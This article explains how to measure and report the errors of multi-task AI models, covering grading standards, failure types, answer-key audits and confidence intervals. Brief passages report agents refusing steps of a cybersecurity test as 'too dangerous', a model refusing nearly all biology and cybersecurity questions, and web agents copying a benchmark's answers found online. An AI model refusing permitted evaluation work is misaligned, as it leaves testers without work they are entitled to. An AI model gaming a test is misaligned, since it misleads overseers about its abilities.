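# How to evaluate and report the errors of broad multi-task AI models

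## What counts as an error when one model does many tasks?

A broad multi-task model is a single AI model that people use for many unrelated jobs, such as answering medical questions, writing programs, reading charts and booking flights. The best-known examples are large language models such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Most earlier AI systems did one job, such as sorting photographs or recognising speech, so each system's mistakes were similar. A broad model's mistakes range from a wrong drug dose to a miscounted row of coffee mugs, and a single score often covers all of them.

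Researchers test these models on benchmarks, which are standard collections of questions and tasks. Each question or task is an item, and each attempt at it is a run. A model's output varies between runs, so NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an intergovernmental network for AI measurement, recommends several runs per item. A grader, which can be a person, a program or another AI model, judges whether each run is correct using an answer key, which may be a reference answer or a scoring rubric. The researchers then combine the results into an aggregate score, usually an average.

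In *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 544 items that most people find easy. One item shows some coffee mugs, and the model must count those at the front that have no steam rising from them (the answer is 4). Each model did each item six times, and another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded each of the 58,752 runs with a yes or a no.

The usual aggregate score is accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that an accuracy figure can refer to either the model's performance on the particular items tested or its expected performance on the larger population of similar questions.

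A failure is any run that the grader did not score as correct, whatever the cause. A model error is a failure caused by the model's own output rather than by a faulty answer key, a careless grader or a bug in the test software.

### Correct by what standard?

An output is wrong only in relation to some standard, and the simplest standard is a fixed answer, such as a letter, number or name. Grading against a fixed answer works poorly when a response is nearly right. One item from Kelly and colleagues asks the model to list the colours of five letters in a neon sign, in order, and a yes-or-no grader cannot record that a response had four of the five right. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a grader that rejected 96.12 because the answer key had 96.124991…, a difference most readers would call rounding. Some benchmarks give partial marks instead, but then someone has to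 choose which scores count as failures. In *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese financial certification exams, the failure analysis covers only responses that scored below half marks (0.5).

A report or a plan has no single right wording, so evaluators write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response meets. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, marks each criterion pass or fail and uses the fraction passed as its base score. The average score doesn't show how the failures are spread across plans, which matters to someone who has to carry one out. An average of 80% could mean that four in five plans met every criterion and the rest met none, or that every plan failed a fifth of its criteria.

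Fixed answers and rubrics only approximate what the user wanted, so they can fail a solution that serves the user or pass one that doesn't. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking item because it found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better than the solution the test expected. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that project maintainers would decline to merge half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs.

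Users can also get part of what they wanted. A customer-service agent (a model that acts through software tools) might identify the problem and verify the customer but never issue the refund. It has done better than an agent that fails at once, and Anthropic recommends partial credit for such cases, but the customer still doesn't have the refund they wanted.

The choice of standard can decide whether a new model looks worse than the old one. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared three successive OpenAI models on IFBench, a benchmark of exact instructions, under both of its official scoring rules. The strict rule scores the response as written, while the loose rule first removes differences in surface formatting. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell from 64.6% to 60.7%, while the loose score stayed at about 69.7%. Both scores are fair measures for different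 users, since a person reading the replies might notice no decline, but a program that expects an exact format would break more often.

### Four ways a run can fail

A run can fail because the model gives a wrong answer, refuses, or reaches a length limit before finishing, or because the test software breaks and no output is recorded. Of the 5,823 failed runs that Kelly and colleagues recorded, 95% were wrong answers, 3% refusals, 2% cut-off outputs and 0.1% software faults. Their questions were short and harmless, and other tests produce very different proportions.

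A model refuses a task when the safeguards its developer built in stop it. Refusals matter most in tests of dangerous skills. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 40 cybersecurity challenges. After getting unexpectedly low scores, they read some of the transcripts. In several, the agent had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" caught only some of the refusals, because models phrase them in many ways.

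Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered some requests in its place. The testing company Vals AI therefore published two sets of scores, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. One set included the older model's answers, and the other counted every refusal as a failure. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, so a low score there is not evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

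A model that hits a length limit may give no final answer, because many current models use much of their allowance on reasoning first. In *JFinBench* this happened mostly to five open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), which sometimes reasoned until they reached the limit. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) scores such runs as wrong but counts them separately from unreadable answers, because the researchers had chosen the limit themselves.

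Faults in the test software can make a model appear to lack knowledge. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity benchmark, SecEval, that allowed five tokens (word fragments) per answer. The service running GPT-5.4 accepted no limit below 16, so it rejected all 2,189 requests. The test software stored the error messages as answers, searched them for the letters A to D, found a few by accident and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With the limit set to 16 tokens, the same model scored 81.4%.

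The cause of a failure affects the score because researchers disagree about which failed runs belong in the denominator. Xu and Wu keep refusals and cut-off outputs but drop errors in the connection to the model. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, keeps everything, software errors included, so that every model has the same denominator. Take 1,000 runs with 850 correct answers, 80 wrong ones, 40 refusals, 20 cut-off outputs and 10 software faults:

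| Runs in the denominator | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All runs, as in *JMed48k* | 850 / 1,000 | 85.0% |
| All except software faults, as in Xu and Wu | 850 / 990 | 85.9% |
| Only runs with a complete answer | 850 / 930 | 91.4% |

Counting only complete answers rewards a model for refusing the hard items. As a remedy, *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a test of web-browsing agents, recommends that evaluators report how many runs they attempted, scored, left unscored, retried and finally lost.

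A model abstains when it declines to answer because it is unsure. An abstention makes no false claim about the question, as a wrong answer would, and it stems from doubt rather than from a prohibition, as a refusal would. It is also a complete response, unlike one cut short by a length limit or a software fault. But an abstention and a refusal may both read "I can't answer that", and a plain accuracy score counts both as failures.

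*JMed48k* deliberately counts abstentions as incorrect, because a licensing exam measures correct answers and a model should not be able to raise its score by skipping difficult questions. The rule is reasonable for an exam, but it makes the score a poor guide to how useful a model would be in a clinic. A model with 85 right answers and 15 wrong ones gets the same score as one with 85 right answers and 15 abstentions, though a doctor would much rather work with the second. The rule seems even odder in the benchmark's image-removal comparison, where a response that the necessary information is unavailable also counts as incorrect.

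### What an average hides

Suppose two models each score 90% on a test of ten tasks with 100 items per task. Model A gets ten items wrong in every task, while Model B gets every item wrong in one task and none wrong in the other nine. If the task Model B fails is reading drug labels, a pharmacist who needs only that task can expect one mistake in ten answers from Model A and a mistake in every answer from Model B. But Model B may be more useful to someone who knows about the gap, because they can use it for the other nine tasks, while Model A needs checking on all ten. The overall score doesn't show which model suits the pharmacist or which tasks need checking.

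The method of averaging made no difference there, because the tasks were equal in size. Now cut the tenth task to 25 items, and let Model A improve a little, to 92% on every task. Researchers can average over items, which means pooling all 925 and dividing the correct ones by the total. Or they can average over tasks, which means working out a percentage for each task and then averaging the ten percentages. If task 1 has n₁ items and accuracy a₁, task 2 has n₂ items and accuracy a₂, and so on up to task J, then:

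- average over items = (n₁a₁ + n₂a₂ + … + n_J a_J) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_J)
- average over tasks = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_J) / J

Model A scores 92% whether we average over items or over tasks. Model B scores 97.3% (900/925) over items but only 90% over tasks, so it is about five points ahead of Model A by the first method and two points behind by the second.

An average over items gives the most weight to the task with the most items, while an average over tasks treats all tasks as equally important. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) object to treating tasks equally in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, which also proposes reporting guidelines. In BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, averaging over tasks gives sports understanding as much influence as causal reasoning.

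The choice of weighting sometimes makes little difference, and only data can show how often it matters. *GENEB* (2026) ranked 40 genomic models on 100 tasks, first weighting each task equally and then weighting each of 13 task categories equally. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.988, where 1 would mean an identical order. Changing the weighting can reverse the order of two models only if they have different strengths and the groups of tasks differ in size. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), which compares search systems, publishes averages over tasks and over whole benchmarks side by side, so readers can check whether the order depends on the weighting.

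An average can also rise while some of the items get worse. Xu and Wu tested three models on 900 items, running each item 50 times per model. They counted an item as reliably worse only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the change passed a statistical test. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average on a set of olympiad mathematics problems rose by 7.3 points, yet 6% of the problems became reliably worse. On IFBench, the average rose by 1.9 points and 8.3% of the items became reliably worse.

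The best-known real case is older than today's broad models and concerns a single task. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products that classified faces as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, with definitive skin-type labels from a dermatologist. The product from the Chinese company Face++ was right 90.0% of the time, but its error rate was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.5% for darker-skinned women. Microsoft's and IBM's products also did poorly on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 20.8% and 34.7%. These women made up 21.3% of the test set but 61.0% to 72.4% of the errors, depending on the product.

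A breakdown by sex alone or by skin type alone would have shown only part of this. Face++ had an error rate of 21.3% for women and 16.5% for darker-skinned people, yet its lowest error rate was for darker-skinned men, at 0.7%. The overall figure also depended on whose photographs were in the test. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark from 2015, darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people and lighter-skinned men made up 59.4%. Applying the four error rates for Face++ to that mix gives an overall accuracy of roughly 97%, with no change to the product.

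## Is the failure the model's or the test's?

In some recorded failures, the model gave a good answer and the grader marked it wrong. The SecEval fault was easy to notice because a score of 0.3% is implausible for a leading model. A few dozen faulty items in a test of a thousand are much harder to spot, since they lower the score by only a few points.

A model can be marked wrong because the answer key is wrong. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions. The question was about a technique in which a draft model proposes words and a main model accepts or rejects them. Test-takers had to say what share the main model would accept if the two models were identical. The key put the share below 1 because of small numerical differences in hardware calculations, but in theory it is exactly 1.

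A question can also have more than one defensible answer. The answer to another item from the same exam depends on the maximum number of load cycles used in a metal-fatigue calculation. The answer key uses 10 million, but *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) points out that 1 million is just as standard.

Graders and test software cause false failures too. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, that led evaluators to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. They also found an airline booking task in which the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price, so an agent that used it properly still couldn't upgrade the passenger.

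### Why the test's share of failures grows

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, the answer key is wrong for 30 of them, and a model answers 98% of the other 970 correctly. The model makes about 19 real errors (970 × 0.02 = 19.4). If it never gives the key's wrong answer on the 30 faulty items, it is marked wrong on all of them too. The evaluators then record about 49 failures, and about 60% of these (30 / 49.4) come from errors in the answer key.

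In general, if w is the fraction of items with wrong keys and a is the model's accuracy on the sound items, the test's share of recorded failures is w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − a)). The number of wrong keys stays the same as models improve, while the number of real errors shrinks:

| Accuracy on sound items | Failures on 970 sound items | Failures on 30 items with wrong keys | Test's share |
|---|---|---|---|
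| 50% | 485 | 30 | 6% |
| 80% | 194 | 30 | 13% |
| 90% | 97 | 30 | 24% |
| 98% | 19.4 | 30 | 61% |
| 99.5% | 4.9 | 30 | 86% |

The table lists every failure on an item with a wrong answer key as the test's fault, although a weak model would have got some of those items wrong even with the correct key.

Wrong answer keys also hide progress. A model that improves from 98% to 99% on the sound items has halved its real errors, but its recorded failures fall only from about 49 to 40.

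The test's share of the failures depends on the assumption that the model never reproduces a wrong key. A model might do so by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the question, guessing the keyed option in a multiple-choice test, or having seen the key in training. If it matched ten of the 30 wrong keys, the test's share would drop to 51%, and ten wrong answers would count as successes.

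### What audits have found

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, and several models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts then made the final decision and passed 668 items unchanged. In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to the items that looked fixable, and in-house experts chose or combined these repairs to produce 1,143 revised items. The other 689 remain uncertain, for example because experts disagreed or lacked the specialist knowledge the item needed.

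Not all of the 1,143 revised items had wrong answer keys. Some needed only a repair to a garbled formula or a corrected worked solution, which has no effect on scoring. The revision still raised accuracy on the text-only questions by roughly 8 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. On the items whose question or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, and its calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. Models had suggested some of the repairs, so part of the gain could come from changing keys towards the answers models usually give, though human experts made the final decisions.

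Yeadon and colleagues, mostly physicists at Durham University, closely reviewed 99 text-only physics questions from the same exam, selecting ones that had an exact answer and needed several steps of reasoning. They judged 16 of the reference answers to be wrong or unphysical and reported them to the organisers. The rate in this selection may not hold for the whole exam. The review is still useful because physics was one of the subjects in which Zhai and colleagues settled least. About two-thirds of the physics problem statements that did not pass their first stage stayed uncertain.

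Tests of agents have more parts that can go wrong. In the airline section of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark from the company Sierra, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings under a written policy. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports errors in 24 of the section's 50 tasks, including wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. Before learning of that result, Kirgis and colleagues audited the same tasks and found 25 faulty ones. In nine, the expected actions conflicted with the airline's policy; eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Despite their similar totals, the two teams disagreed about nine tasks, so the number of faulty tasks found depends partly on who reviews them.

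Kirgis and colleagues then removed the 25 faulty tasks and recalculated the results of 13 agents. The average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five of its runs rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies a share of only 1.6% on the removed tasks, which fits the assumption that models seldom reproduce a wrong answer key. However, the low share is partly a result of how the researchers searched for faulty tasks, because they had developed their checklist from tasks that almost every agent failed.

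*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' results on all 50 tasks with their results on only the 26 in which Cuadron and colleagues had found no error. On the 26 tasks, every agent was more accurate, and almost all did better on safety and on predictability, which includes calibration. The improvement in predictability makes sense, since an agent that solves a task and is confident about it will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency between runs and robustness to changed conditions did not reliably improve. One likely reason for the consistency result is that an agent fails an impossible task every time, which counts as perfect consistency.

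### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench Verified, a model repairs a fault in a real program, and the repair counts as correct if the program then passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keeping 500. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

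OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first came from an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the hidden tests enforced particular details of the solution. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the problem description, so many valid repairs failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description had left out, and the remaining seven had other faults. A model that solved every problem in the benchmark except these 82 would score 83.6%, compared with the best score at the time of 80.9%.

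The second reason was that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly require. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from the program's release notes. Models that have not seen the answer to a faulty item therefore wrongly fail it, while models that have seen the answer can wrongly pass. OpenAI believed that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, though its evaluations still use 484 of the 500 problems.

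### How to audit a test

These audits differ in detail, but their methods combine into one procedure:

1. Choose the items to check. The best candidates are those that all strong models fail and those that strong models fail more often than weak ones. Kirgis and colleagues looked for both. The auditors should add a random sample of items that models passed.
2. Read the full record of each run, to separate refusals and software faults from wrong answers.
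3. Solve the item again without looking at the key. Experts should do this, and several models can make repeated attempts alongside them. If the models agree with each other and contradict the key, the item needs a closer look. Their agreement doesn't prove that the key is wrong, since models can share a mistake.
4. Review the competing answers blind. At least two reviewers should work separately, without knowing which answer is the key and which came from a model, and someone else should settle their disagreements.
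5. Sort the items into sound, repairable and uncertain, using rules written in advance. Zhai and colleagues accepted an item only if they had positive evidence that it was valid; finding no fault was not enough.
6. Score every model again on the revised test, and publish the old and new scores with a list of the changes.

Blind review matters for AI reviewers as well as human ones. When Yeadon and colleagues gave seven models faulty physics solutions and told them the wrong answers were correct, the models reported errors 66 percentage points less often than when they were given the correct answers.

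If many models have taken the test, item discrimination can help with the first step. It is the correlation, across models, between success on one item and the total score on all the others. Suppose five models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on the rest of a test. An item that only the best three get right has a discrimination of 0.87, and one that only the worst two get right has a discrimination of −0.87. A negative value suggests that the answer key is wrong, because the strong models may be giving the true answer while some weak ones happen to pick the answer marked correct.

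*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies this method to 567 items from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and 1,000 from its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The data come from OpenEval, an archive of models' answers to individual items. One MMLU item had a discrimination of 0.84. Two others had values near zero or below, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on them. MMLU-Pro had a smaller proportion of items with low discrimination, as its designers had intended, but some of its items still discriminated poorly even though experts had reviewed them. The discrimination values changed little when the researchers varied the set of models.

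A low discrimination value is only a reason to inspect an item, because the item may test a skill that the rest of the benchmark barely covers, or the strong models may have learned the same mistake from similar training data. The statistic also misses some of the worst answer keys. If every model fails an item, the scores on it don't vary and its discrimination is undefined, so auditors need to look separately for items that no model passes.

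### Right answers from bad reasoning

A run can also pass when it shouldn't. Kirgis and colleagues describe web-browsing agents that found a benchmark's own data online and copied the answers. The OpenEval analysis found a less obvious problem in a set of 1,000 deduction puzzles from an older benchmark, bAbI. A typical puzzle says that sheep are afraid of mice and that Jessica is a sheep, and asks what Jessica fears. When the researchers grouped the puzzles by which models solved them, the groups largely matched which animal was the correct answer. A model that tends to answer "wolf", perhaps because people commonly fear wolves, could get many of the puzzles right without any deduction.

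Yeadon and colleagues measured how often answers that look right are based on faulty reasoning. They asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to solve 79 of the physics questions in numbered steps, and looked for the first false step in each of the 237 solutions. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 contained an error.

Most of those errors did little harm. In eight solutions the model corrected the error or made it while exploring an idea, in seven the error concerned a side claim, and in seven it was a calculation slip that did not change the answer. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. One of these problems asked for the effect of a mute on a violin's bridge on a certain resonance frequency. The model's answer, that the mute lowers it, was correct, but the reason it gave was a decrease in amplitude, which is a different quantity.

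Two in 154 is a low rate, but the study excluded multiple-choice questions to limit lucky guesses, so other tests may well have more false successes. The researchers also knew the reference answers when they labelled the errors, which could have made it easier to miss subtle mistakes in solutions that reached the right answer. Whether a right answer with faulty reasoning should count as a failure depends on the purpose of the test. It may not matter to someone who only needs the number, but a teacher who wants to show students the derivation can't use it.

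### Does checking only failures inflate the score?

If reviewers check only a model's failures, its score can only rise or stay the same, because they never overturn a pass. This is true even if the test has as many false successes as false failures. Reviewers add to the bias whenever they wrongly call a sound item faulty. Kirgis and colleagues had two AI models check failed τ-bench runs, with instructions to stop if a run had not failed. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 tasks, but the human reviewers considered 12 of those sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, of which the reviewers considered nine sound.

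Starting an audit from one model's failures can also bias comparisons between models. If auditors delete the faulty items they find, that model loses only failures, while another model may lose some passes. OpenAI's audit started from o3's failures, so its 59.4% figure is weak evidence about the 362 problems it did not check, and the audit could not measure how often the hidden tests accepted incorrect repairs.

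The objection has less force against HLE-Verified. Zhai and colleagues checked every item, whether or not models had passed it, and scores still went up. Wrong answer keys on very hard questions do seem to lower scores on balance. But they didn't check each model's reasoning, so the corrected scores still include lucky passes.

Checking a random sample of passes shows how much false passes could change the score. In the example of 1,000 items, the model has 951 passes and 49 failures, a score of 95.1%. Removing the 30 wrongly keyed items raises it to 98.0% (951 / 970). If reviewers then check 200 of the passes and find that four are false, about 19 of the 951 would be false at that rate, and the score would fall to 96.1% (932 / 970). But four in 200 is a rough estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. At 5% the score would be 93.1%, below the original 95.1%,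 so with a sample of this size the reviewers could not tell whether the original score was too low or too high.

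## How often does the model fail, and does it fail the same task every time?

An error rate from a test is an estimate, because the items are only a sample of the questions a model could face. Suppose a model fails 10 of 500 items. Its error rate on the test is 2%, but another 500 items of the same kind might produce six failures or fifteen. The standard error measures this uncertainty: it is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate when evaluators repeat a test with fresh items. For n unrelated items with one run each and an observed error rate of p,

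standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model fails 2% of 500 test items, the standard error is 0.63 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from 0.8% to 3.2%. If evaluators ran many such tests, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true error rate. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many items.

The formula is much older than AI benchmarks, but developers often published scores without it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, noted that they usually printed the best score in bold without necessarily checking whether the lead could be due to chance. Miller recommended publishing a standard error with every score and comparing models item by item. Suppose a second model fails 20 of the same 500 items, including all ten that the first model failed. If we treat the two scores as unrelated, the difference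 is 2.0 ± 2.1 points, which could be due to chance. Comparing the models item by item narrows this to 2.0 ± 1.2 points, because the items on which both models got the same result cancel out.

The formula is unreliable on small tests, and it breaks down when a model fails nothing. With p = 0 the standard error is also 0, as if 20 clean items had proved the model perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small tests in which they knew the true rate. With 100 items, the intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927:

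(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 10 failures in 500 items, the Wilson interval runs from 1.1% to 3.6%, slightly higher than the simple interval. For 0 failures in 20 items, it runs from 0% to 16%.

### Related items and repeated runs

Both formulas assume that the items are unrelated, but many benchmarks include several questions about one passage or several versions of one problem. A model that misreads a passage may fail every question about it, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten questions about ten passages.

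Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template yields many versions with different names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored a small model on each draw. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each draw contained one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points when it contained ten problems from each of ten templates.

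The usual correction treats each group of related items as a cluster. If every cluster has m items and the results within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). The standard error doesn't change when ρ is 0, and each cluster counts as a single item when ρ is 1. If the 500 items above were 125 clusters of four with a correlation of 0.15, the factor would be √1.45, or about 1.2, and the margin would grow from ± 1.2 points to ± 1.5. The size of the correction varies a lot between benchmarks. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on one reading test, DROP, but raised it by only 10% on another, RACE-H.

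Repeated runs of the same item form a cluster too. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. A model's 495 runs therefore provide much less information about new problems than single runs on 495 different problems would, and a confidence interval that treats the runs as independent is only about half as wide as it should be.

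If N problems each get R runs, the variance of the average score (its squared standard error) is (b + w/R) / N, where b is the variance of the true success rate between problems and w is the average variance between runs on the same problem. Extra problems reduce the whole variance, while extra runs reduce only the part due to w. For the median model in the programming study, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repetition becomes worthwhile once adding a problem takes more resources than about 3.5 runs. They used a low temperature, which makes a model's output less random, so repetition might help more at a higher temperature.

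Running the model more times on the same tasks gives a much better estimate of how often it fails on those tasks. But *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) points out that more runs cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

### When a test finds no failures

When all n independent runs succeed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that every run succeeds is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is 2.996.

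To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 runs, evaluators need about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs, so they need about 47,000 runs in total.

Medical researchers use the rule when a drug trial finds no cases of a particular side effect. Its origin is unknown, but it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same mathematics to AI safety tests. The AdvBench test has 520 prompts that ask for harmful content. If a model gives no harmful responses to these prompts, its rate of harmful responses could still be as high as 0.57%, or 5,700 in a million similar requests.

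A clean result is even weaker evidence about rare harms. Kaur compares harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. A model with the higher rate is 0.77 times as likely to pass all 520 prompts as a model with the lower rate. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still give the higher rate a 44% chance after the model passes every prompt.

The rule also requires the runs to be independent. Evaluators who reach 30,000 runs by repeating 300 prompts 100 times each learn a lot about those prompts. But if the model fails some prompts every time and others never, the sample size is effectively 300, and the model could still fail up to 1% of all prompts every time.

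Evaluators also have to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that reviews of drug trials ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects, and evaluators should ask how thoroughly graders looked for failures. If a grader misses half of all failures and records none in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate doubles from about 3/n to about 6/n.

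A few successful runs of a single prompt are weak evidence that the model is reliable, since three successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of 63%. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), a small Gemma model still gave unsafe responses in about 5.5% of runs at that setting.

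### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two models can each fail 5% of runs and behave very differently. Suppose Model C fails the same 5% of items every time and always passes the rest, while Model D has a 5% chance of failing each run, whatever the item. If a user can recognise a failure and try again, Model D will almost always succeed within four runs, but retrying doesn't help with Model C. If the user instead needs four correct runs in a row, Model C succeeds on 95% of items and Model D on 81% (0.95⁴).

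Two measures help separate tasks a model fails every time from tasks it fails only sometimes. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs on an item succeeds, and the second, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. pass@k suits work in which someone can check the results and keep a good one, such as code with reliable tests. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench* for jobs like customer service, where an agent has to get the same kind of request right every time.

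If θ is the true success rate on an item, pass@k is 1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ and pass^k is θᵏ. Evaluators don't know θ, so they estimate both from n runs with c successes. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a:

- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Take an item with five successes in six runs. Its pass@1 is 5/6. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, and every choice includes at least one success, so pass@4 is 1. Only five of the 15 choices leave out the failed run, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 1/3. The other possible results of six runs are:

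| Successes in 6 runs | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures are too rough to judge a single item. A model that passes an item six times out of six could still have a failure rate of 39% on it. The figures become informative when evaluators average them over hundreds of items.

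*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business tasks with 20 runs each, gives (c/n)ᵏ as a shortcut for estimating pass^k, the chance that k runs of a task all succeed, from c successes in n runs. The shortcut overestimates pass^k on average, especially with few runs. For k = 4, it gives 48% instead of 33% for five successes in six runs, and 66% instead of 63% for 18 in 20.

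Published results often lack the data to show how often a model fails or whether it fails the same task every time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) observes that many papers report only pass@1, often from a single run, and rarely state the number of runs.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues designed Humanity's First Exam to test whether models get easy questions right every time, both when a question is repeated and when it is slightly changed. They wrote new questions for 23 basic skills, such as counting objects or sorting a list. They kept a question only if it was easy to explain, needed no expertise, and would make a leading model look absurd for failing it. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four runs. This left 321 seed prompts.

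The researchers then wrote four variants of each seed by changing names, clause order or image details, while keeping the skill and difficulty the same. They kept a variant only if at least one model in a panel of seven failed it. For six seeds they couldn't find four such variants, so 315 families of five prompts remained.

Next, four people attempted each seed with pen and paper, without calculators, web search or AI. The researchers removed 64 families in which fewer than three of the four people solved the seed. They removed another 115 after an audit found problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task. Finally, they dropped one variant from each remaining family, which left 136 families of four prompts, or 544 prompts in all.

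On the 136 final seeds, people gave the right answer 90.8% of the time, typically in about a minute. This accuracy is partly due to the filter, which kept only seeds with human accuracy of at least 75%. Each person tried a seed only once and nobody tried the variants, so there is no human score for consistency.

Each family has four prompts with six runs each, or 24 runs in total. The main score, family pass^4, estimates the chance that 16 of these runs, four on each prompt, all succeed. It is the product of the four prompts' pass^4 values in each family, averaged over the 136 families. The table shows seven of the 18 models at their highest reasoning settings. The last column gives the score each model would get if all 16 runs were independent and succeeded at the model's average rate.

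| Model | One run (pass@1) | Four runs of one prompt (pass^4) | All 16 runs of a family | If runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |
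| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

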